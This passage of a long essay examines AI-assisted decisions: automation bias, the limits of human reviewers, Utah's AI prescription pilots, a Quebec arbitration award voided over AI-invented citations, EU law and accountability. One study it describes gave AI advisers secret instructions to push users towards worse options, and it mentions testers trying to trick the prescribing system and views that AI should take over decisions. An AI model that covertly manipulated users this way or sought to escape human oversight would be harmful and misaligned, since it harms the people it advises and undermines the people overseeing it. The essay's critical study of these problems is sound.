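|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying that they did not know. Putting money at stake led them to ask for the AI's advice less often and improved their accuracy, but they still said they did not know far less often than people without AI. The AI's wrong advice also made them more confident. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

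Film trivia is very different from medicine. People had little to check the advice against, and anyone used to a good chatbot had some reason to trust this one. Marcoccia and colleagues found that leading models answered most of the questions correctly, so people using a better system would often have been right to follow its advice. But the result matters wherever a machine gives its answer and a person handles the doubtful cases, because seeing the answer may make that person less likely to admit that they don't know and that the machine's answer is unreliable.

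People can also fail to notice bad advice in more personal decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about matters such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. At least three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful, whether the decision was financial or emotional.

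Expertise doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read breast X-rays with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed significantly more of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a very small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts make the safest reviewers.

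### Why a more accurate system can be harder to review

A reviewer who improves a mediocre system can make a good one worse. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers, and let *e* be the share that are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and mistakenly overrules a share *f* of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

A reviewer who corrects half of a system's errors and overrules 5% of its right answers raises accuracy only if the system is wrong often enough. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer adds 10 percentage points and loses 4, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer adds 2.5 points and loses 4.75, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.75%. The reviewer might still be worth having in the second case if the corrected errors would have killed someone and the new ones only cause delay.

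The calculation assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert, which is optimistic. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Someone who has approved 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

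*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the human and fall short of it when that was the AI. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

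Pairs tended to lose on decisions, where someone picks from given options. They did better at creating things such as text, though few of the experiments tested this. Most of the systems were older than today's, but later results are similar. Adding doctors to GPT-4 made no measurable difference in Goh's trial, and adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's made the forecast worse.

AI can still help people do their work. In Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft tested its own agent, which helps security staff sort reports of fraudulent emails. Assisted analysts' verdicts were 77% more accurate than those of an unassisted control group. This shows that the tool helped the staff, but not whether the staff improved on the tool.

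### Rejecting good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the opposite failure, too little trust in a machine, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched a formula make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. When a formula and a person made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the formula faster.

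By contrast, the analysts followed an agent 86% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that Dietvorst's participants saw the formula's errors, while the analysts heard reasonable arguments for choices that no outcome could prove wrong. If so, people will trust AI too little when its mistakes are easy to see and too much when they are hidden, as they are in most open-ended decisions.

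Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew was under extreme stress and rejected that information.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers judge an algorithm's advice better than other people do. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified targets in a hypothetical task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public, of similar age and education, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they were less prone to automation bias.

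Training may be the reason, since all cadets learn about AI and military decision-making. But the academy also selects its students, and the participants volunteered for a little course credit. They also answered a 12-minute survey in much calmer conditions than those on the bridge of a warship.

### Admissions officers who ignored the difference

The clearest evidence that experts can resist a machine's influence comes from a field experiment in the admissions office of a highly selective American university. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on its predicted chance of admission.

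The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but were trained on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each application, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. A higher score did not meaningfully raise the applicant's probability of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

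Lee's experiment shows that an arbitrary difference between models had little effect on who got in. This could happen whether officers used the scores sensibly as a small part of a full review or never looked at them. The experiment does not show that officers rejected good advice, because neither score was known to be better for a given applicant.

Lee's experiment and the Anthropic trial both randomised which of two defensible inputs an expert received, but their results were almost opposite. The kind of help the experts got probably explains much of the difference. Admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and an established way of reading them, and the machine added one number. Anthropic's analysts had an agent that did the analysis with them and gave arguments for its choices along the way. The second arrangement will become more common as agents take over more of the work.

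In other field studies that Lee and colleagues summarise, human reviewers also sometimes improved on the algorithm. Staff at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. At an office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the office took up cases involving Black and White children. Workers reduced that gap to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges widened the racial disparity in bail decisions by overruling the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable White ones.

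### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies do not protect the public and can make matters worse by legitimising a flawed system. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, and if something goes wrong, a front-line employee takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system.

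Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The hotline staff noticed wrong scores, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because the same studies show that the quality of oversight depends heavily on the people, the tool and the information each has. An agency has to test its own reviewers, because it cannot assume that they will resemble the hotline staff rather than the Kentucky judges.

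### Advice only where it helps

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess point out that a recommendation can act as a default. A judge may hesitate to release someone the software has labelled high-risk, because the judge will look worse if that person commits a crime. In their model, an algorithm can improve decisions by sometimes withholding its recommendation.

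In an invented example, a hospital has 600 routine cases and 400 unusual ones. In the routine cases, the system is right 90% of the time and doctors 80%. In the unusual cases, the system is right 60% of the time and doctors 75%. The doctors follow any advice they receive.

| When the system gives advice | Right on routine cases | Right on unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 540 | 240 | 780 |
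| Never | 480 | 300 | 780 |
| Routine cases only | 540 | 300 | 840 |

Advising doctors on every case gains nothing overall, but advising them only on routine cases gives 60 more correct decisions. To choose those cases, the hospital must know where its doctors do better than the system, and it can only learn this by recording some decisions they make without help. A system that withheld advice only when its confidence was low would still give advice in cases where it is confident but the doctors do better.

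McLaughlin and Spiess found some support for the idea when they tested related designs in an online experiment that imitated hiring. Their experiment doesn't show whether it works for doctors or judges, who may treat silence as a hint.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer could also write down a decision before seeing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which will make them hard to sell.

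The newer experiments are less encouraging. In two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether they could choose to ask for advice or saw it automatically. Anthropic's analysts often gave up a stated preference when the agent opposed it. That doesn't rule out a benefit from deciding first, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to state a view. A supervisor could at least use a record of first decisions to see how often the agent changes people's minds.

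凤凰网 reports that the researchers suggest having agents ask for the user's position first, or present the strongest arguments for both options. The trial tested neither approach. In the farming example, an agent that showed both measures would report a 5% gain per hectare and a 1.9% gain per dollar, and the analyst would have to decide which mattered to the cooperative.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) takes this further by having agents identify the defensible choices in an analysis, run the alternatives and check the results. Across ten published studies, some conclusions grew stronger, some became hard to sustain, and others depended on particular choices. This can direct a reviewer to the few choices that need attention, but the paper did not test whether reviewers decide better with this information.

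An expert can also specify the important choices before the agent starts. In the experiment on vaccine labels, the share of agents that concluded the "vaccine" was harmful rose from 12% to 28% when the instructions stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 46% when the instructions also explained which measurements came after the exposure. This is evidence that clear instructions reduce an agent's bias, though they evidently did not remove it.

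### Fewer cases, read properly

All of these designs need a reviewer with enough time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Frequent approval requests don't solve this, since Anthropic says users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its coding agent can instead show a complete plan for approval before it starts, when the method is still easy to change, but the company's description doesn't include a test of whether people catch more errors this way.

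Another option is to review a sample. A doctor with ten hours to check 1,000 decisions can spend 36 seconds on each, or choose 100 at random and spend six minutes on each. Sampling gives a much better estimate of how often the system goes wrong, but it misses any errors in the other 900. It is therefore better suited to decisions that people can reverse, such as rejecting an expense claim, than to decisions about surgery.

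The estimate depends on how well the reviewer spots errors, which random sampling does not measure. An organisation can measure this by secretly planting known mistakes among the cases, such as a joined-up data series whose definition changes halfway through, and removing them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted mistakes, they are probably missing about 40% of similar real ones.

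## Where may AI decide today, and who should have the authority?

In October 2025 Utah signed an agreement that gives an AI system *decision authority* over prescription renewals, which normally require a medical licence. The system comes from Doctronic, a health technology company. A doctor approves each renewal at first, but Utah plans to have doctors review only a sample later.

### How the renewals work

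The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out how an AI system may renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for a human, the case goes to a doctor. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose.

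The list of about 190 drugs includes statins, antidepressants, inhalers and birth control pills, but no controlled substances or injectables. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that each renewal costs $4 and quotes one of the company's founders calling the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

The agreement requires approval in advance only for the first 250 patients in total. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it has gone out, and after that they review 5% to 10% a month. Becker's, however, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make at least 2,250, since the list has at least nine classes. The agreement lists the rates that Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. By the 3/*n* rule,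 even if there were no serious errors in 250 patients, the true error rate could still be 1.2%.

### The first five months

Utah published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which are shown below as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What the system did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
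| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 87 |

The system and the doctor agreed in about 848 cases out of 1,000. In 87 of the 152 disagreements, the system was more cautious than the doctor.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) cites a higher figure, 97%, and calls the results very reasonable. That is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors approved, which leaves about 22 of the 720 that neither would approve. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the score. If both doctors had been required to approve, the score could not have exceeded 91%.

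The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since started an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, though the doctors and the system could still be making the same mistakes.

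Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more requests. Suppose a looser setting renewed 60 of the 87 prescriptions that the system had referred to a doctor needlessly, but also 10 of the 193 that did need more information. Patients would get 70 more quick renewals, and a doctor would have objected to one in seven of them, compared with about one in eleven of the system's current renewals. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to people who have to wait for a doctor, which the agreement rates don't measure.

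### What the system cannot see

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so we can learn little from the results about facts it failed to gather. For example, a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the system can't (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026).

Utah considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record leaves out, including kidney tests, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. For example, a patient taking the diabetes drug metformin might have failing kidneys but a regular refill history.

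The office still decided against a strict requirement, mainly because ordinary renewals often happen without the full record too. Most states let pharmacists give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone, and doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could shut out the people most likely to benefit. The office recommended that Doctronic offer to fetch the record or arrange a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines.

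The comparison is sensible, and the office admits its weak point, which is that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. The office is less convincing when it argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record would matter most, because in the same memorandum it proposed changes for five drugs the state had approved only a few months earlier. It proposed taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list. It also wanted laboratory results on file for patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

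About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases. Seven months in, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. A doctor was therefore still approving the AI's recommendations, even though the pilot is the best-known case of an AI allowed to prescribe without a doctor.

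### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep getting refills without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

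The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. It invited the board to examine the data and help assess future pilots.

The reply addresses the danger to patients in April 2026, but not in the later phases, which the board had most reason to worry about. In the state's favour, its memorandum describes how doctors often handle refills in practice, while the board described how they should. The board's complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because a state should consult the people who oversee licences before it lets software do licensed work. The state appears to have accepted this, since it later set up a joint working group with the board.

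The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

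### From renewals to new prescriptions

Later in 2026 Utah went beyond renewals, which continue a treatment a doctor has already chosen for the patient. An app from Nolla Health can now choose the first treatment itself for adults with acne that is not severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the app works from photographs of the face and structured medical data, and can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

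Both pilots loosen supervision in stages.

| Doctors' review | Doctronic, under its agreement | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review soon afterwards | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, in a stage covering 500 patients |
| Review of a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals, monthly | Weekly |

Nolla's system has a harder job, because no earlier doctor has confirmed the diagnosis, but its mistakes should usually do less harm. An acne cream that doesn't work is a nuisance, while an unsuitable blood thinner can kill. By the threshold formula for treatment, a machine should have more freedom where a false alarm does little harm, and Utah has in effect applied that rule. The main danger is that the app treats a more serious condition as acne. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96%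 of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show whether any of the rest would have been dangerous.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had warned about this kind of expansion in a March commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that Mello raised the risk of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Nolla's pilot isn't quite that, because a different company applied separately and worked with the medical board before launch. Doctronic's plans are closer to it, since its founders hope to add new drugs, possibly including injectable ones, once they have shown that the system is safe.

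The state had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it prepared its slides for the board. It is considering several long-term models, one of which would treat an AI system rather like a young doctor, with federal evaluation in place of medical school, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing discipline by the licensing authority. The comparison is limited because a developer can replace a model overnight, while a resident who has handled 500 cases well will be much the same doctor next month. A licence would therefore have to cover only one version of a system and lapse when the developer makes a major change.

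### An arbitrator that drafts

Arbitration is a private alternative to court. The two sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an *award*, which courts can overturn only on narrow grounds. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must consent to its use. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the final version. The association says the system is unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts.

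These limits make decisions much less open-ended. The parties have already chosen what to argue about and which documents count, nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and a contract supplies most of the standards. The remaining questions can still be difficult, such as whether a delay was the builder's fault. The human arbitrator keeps the formal authority, but that authority means little if they sign whatever the system drafts, and reviewers often accept advice too readily.

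### The award that cited cases nobody could find

A Canadian case shows what can happen without such an agreement. A Montreal care home claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health service for a period when, it said, it had beds available but was not paid. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because notice of the dispute had arrived long after the contract's 90-day deadline.

The care home and its association went to court, and on 22 April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside. The judgment, the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), reviews the five legal sources the arbitrator had relied on: an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. None existed, and the reference numbers given for the three court decisions led to other cases.

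Justice Sheehan found, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI and not checked the result. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten names, so they were entitled to that person's judgement. The judge accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and wrote that there is nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool.

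The court overturned the award because of who had apparently decided the case and how, not because it found the arbitrator's answer wrong. It rejected the care home's separate argument that the deadline was unlawful, noting that a higher court had already upheld a similar notice requirement. A new arbitrator could examine the claim and dismiss it again. The case is an unusually clear example of authority mattering apart from accuracy. Justice Sheehan added that minor use of AI, or use on a less important point, might lead to a different result.

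Invented citations are strong evidence that a language model wrote part of the award and that nobody checked it, but they don't prove that the model chose the outcome. The arbitrator might have decided first and then asked for supporting text. The court answered that writing the reasons is part of deciding. It quoted an observation from an earlier judgment that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. If so, an arbitrator who lets a model write the reasons skips the step most likely to change their mind.

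The judgment's account of the technology is weaker. It describes computer programs as following programmed logic towards a predetermined result, and therefore as too rigid for decisions that call for discretion. This fits MYCIN fairly well, but not a language model, which can weigh a party's circumstances in prose and may give different answers on different days. The court's reasons for protecting the parties' choice of arbitrator don't depend on this description, so they would still apply to a much better system.

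Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind, and sums up the rule as letting AI assist with a decision but not drive it. The rule will be hard to enforce. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without glaring errors such as invented cases. An arbitrator who simply signed a flawless AI draft might produce the same document as one who used AI only for routine research. As models invent fewer sources, courts will lose the kind of evidence that exposed the arbitrator in the Canadian case, and they may have to ask for records of how arbitrators worked.

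### What European law requires

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The regulation allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

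A human step at the end, such as an employee clicking "approve", doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only calculated a score, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

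The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its *high-risk* category includes AI used in hiring, in credit scoring, and in helping judges or arbitrators apply the law to the facts. Article 14, which mentions automation bias by name, requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch, which Green wanted agencies to do before using an algorithm.

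The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The original date therefore does not reliably show which duties apply to a particular bank or hospital today.

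### Who answers for a bad decision?

The most common argument for keeping people in charge is that somebody has to answer for mistakes. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose their licence, but an AI system has no career to lose and cannot feel ashamed.

Utah's pilot shows how easily a company can accept responsibility in one document and disclaim it in another. The state's agreement with Doctronic makes the company fully responsible for running the system and preserves patients' right to sue. Becker's reports that the company bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Yet Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting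 the cap for renewals made under the pilot.

Under the agreement, the licensing authority also promised not to pursue a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided that the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for it. Naming the doctor would then provide little human accountability, and it would be more honest to name the company instead.

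But these are faults in the contract, and the state can correct them. A company can pay compensation, carry insurance and lose its permission to operate, and it may have more money than a doctor. Accountability is a strong reason to make a particular person or organisation answer for each decision, but a weaker reason to have a person make every decision, especially if that person is there mainly to take the blame.

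Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). If an AI system were legally responsible for harm, the people who built and sold it might escape liability. It is harder to say how much oversight is enough. For bail decisions, which concern a person's freedom, "under human oversight" could mean that a judge decides every case or that a judge reads one case in twenty. The Pope also called for institutions to put agreed principles into practice, and the effect of an oversight rule would depend largely on which of these meanings they chose.

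### Reasons and the chance to object

People usually want to know why a decision went against them. The Quebec Superior Court supports requiring written reasons because they make arbitrary decisions less likely, help the parties decide what to do next and strengthen public trust. The court worried that people would lose confidence if they believed an opaque machine had made the decision.

A language model can write pages of reasons, and they may be clearer than a busy official's. The Quebec award also included reasons, with footnotes. But a well-written explanation may not describe what produced the answer. This is also true of people, as Compton and Jansen argued about experts. The Texas magistrates who disagreed about similar bail cases could presumably all have defended their decisions, and nobody can test whether a magistrate would have decided the same case differently if only the defendant's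 age had changed.

If its owner allows it, an investigator can read a software system's logs and test it repeatedly. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which is more than most surgeries record about a refill. Logs and tests don't reveal everything about how a model works, but they can show whether it treats similar patients differently. Patterns of unfairness across thousands of cases could therefore be easier to find in a software system than in a human institution, but only if the company shares its records.

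The right to object matters more than either kind of explanation, because it can change the result. Whoever hears the objection must be able to consider facts the system missed and have the power to overrule it. Even this may not be enough, since Robodebt continued for years despite many successful appeals. Because few people appeal, a good appeal system also has to pass successful objections to somebody who can repair the system or switch it off for everyone else.

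### What people lose by waiting for a human

The first argument for letting machines decide is that some people now get no decision at all. A new patient in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while Doctronic's system can respond within minutes. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, though only some of those patients stopped because they could not get a renewal.

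A calculation with invented figures shows what the argument depends on. It assumes that 1,000 patients have prescriptions about to run out, and that going without the drug seriously harms one in ten.

| | Patients who go without | Harmed by going without | Harmed by an unsuitable renewal | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, hard to reach | 100 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Doctors, easy to reach | 20 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
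| AI system | 10 | 1 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Here one renewal in 300 does serious harm when doctors issue it, and one in 150 when the AI does. The AI is still the safer choice where doctors are hard to reach, but it is more dangerous where they are easy to reach. Both sides in Utah could therefore be right about different patients. To settle the matter, the state would need to know how many of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone without a renewal, which its early reports did not measure.

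Consistency is another advantage. Bail in Harris County depended partly on which magistrate was on duty. A single system can apply one standard to everyone, but it can also repeat the same mistake in every case. If one careless doctor misreads a guideline, the harm is limited to that doctor's patients and a colleague may notice, but if a model used by half the clinics in a state makes the same error, no differing decisions nearby will reveal it. The case for consistency is therefore strongest where people regularly test the system against outcomes.

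### Doing a task and governing

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), and that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both said they favoured keeping humans in charge, without mentioning Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

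Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, as Newsweek reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story. All of these executives sell AI systems and compete with each other, so their statements are better read as positions than as evidence.

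Amodei's distinction is useful. A passenger who lets a car drive still chooses the destination, and a patient who lets software renew a prescription gives it no say over health policy. Most of what institutions now delegate to AI falls on the task side of the distinction.

However, a task repeated often enough can become a form of government. Robodebt's formula calculated individual benefit debts, but applying it across the country amounted to a new welfare policy. A bail program that sets the acceptable risk for a whole city also goes beyond helping with individual cases. Who chose a system's aim and limits, and whether anyone can still change them, is a better guide to whether it is governing than the size of each decision.

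Utah's arrangement passes that test for now. Officials approved the drug list, can order changes to it, and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. That power is easy to use while the pilot is small and a doctor approves every renewal. If most of the state's renewals went through one company, and clinics no longer employed staff to handle them, officials could still legally switch the system off, but patients might have no other way to get their renewals.

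## How long will it take?

A forecast about AI and decisions could refer to any of three dates. The *ability date* is when a system can first make a certain kind of decision well, the *evidence date* is when someone has shown this convincingly, and the *authority date* is when an institution lets the system decide. These dates can come in any order. For example, Utah agreed to give Doctronic's system authority over prescription renewals before the state had robust evidence of the benefits. Australia kept using income averaging for years after critics had shown that it produced false debts.

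There can be a long gap between showing that a system predicts better than people and letting it make the decisions. In 1979, Dawes published evidence that a simple formula predicted students' later ratings better than an admissions committee did. More than 40 years later, admissions officers at the university in Lee's experiment were still deciding who got in.

Many people also rate AI's ability highly without wanting to use it. Anthropic (2026) published a late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that about three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, but nearly half wanted no AI in their own work.

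### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2017, Jaakkola told Communications of the ACM that AI was "nowhere near" common-sense reasoning in open-ended situations. This was a claim about ability, and it gave no date, so nobody can strictly call it wrong. But nine years later a model scored 70% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which is sooner than most readers would have expected from "nowhere near". Jaakkola's other claim, that AI was nowhere near replacing people in various respects, has held up better. In November 2026, Hong found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

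Moxie's claim that AI would never predict anything unexpected was too pessimistic. Moxie also thought it would take a "really long time" before anyone trusted a machine with medical decisions, and that forecast was more accurate. Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic eight years after the forecast, and seven months into the pilot a doctor was still approving the renewals.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, erred in the other direction. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would obviously outperform them within five years. In March 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus knew of no radiologist whom AI had replaced (Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*). That is one critic's impression, not a count, and it doesn't settle whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do. Hinton's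 mistake was to base his advice only on a forecast of AI's ability, when the advice made sense only if hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists. A country that followed it would have trained no new radiologists for years while its hospitals still needed them.

Marcus also quotes Elon Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million robotaxis within about a year. But the essay collects failed hype, so it naturally contains forecasts that were too bold, and some of Marcus's own doubts have held up better than others. In it, he ridiculed predictions that AI would match Nobel Prize winners by 2026 or 2027, partly because models could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles, a reason that is now out of date.

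Experts have recently been too cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% a year. Mathematicians and AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. One early success doesn't prove that 60% was a bad estimate, but few people who held it can have expected a solution within about a year.

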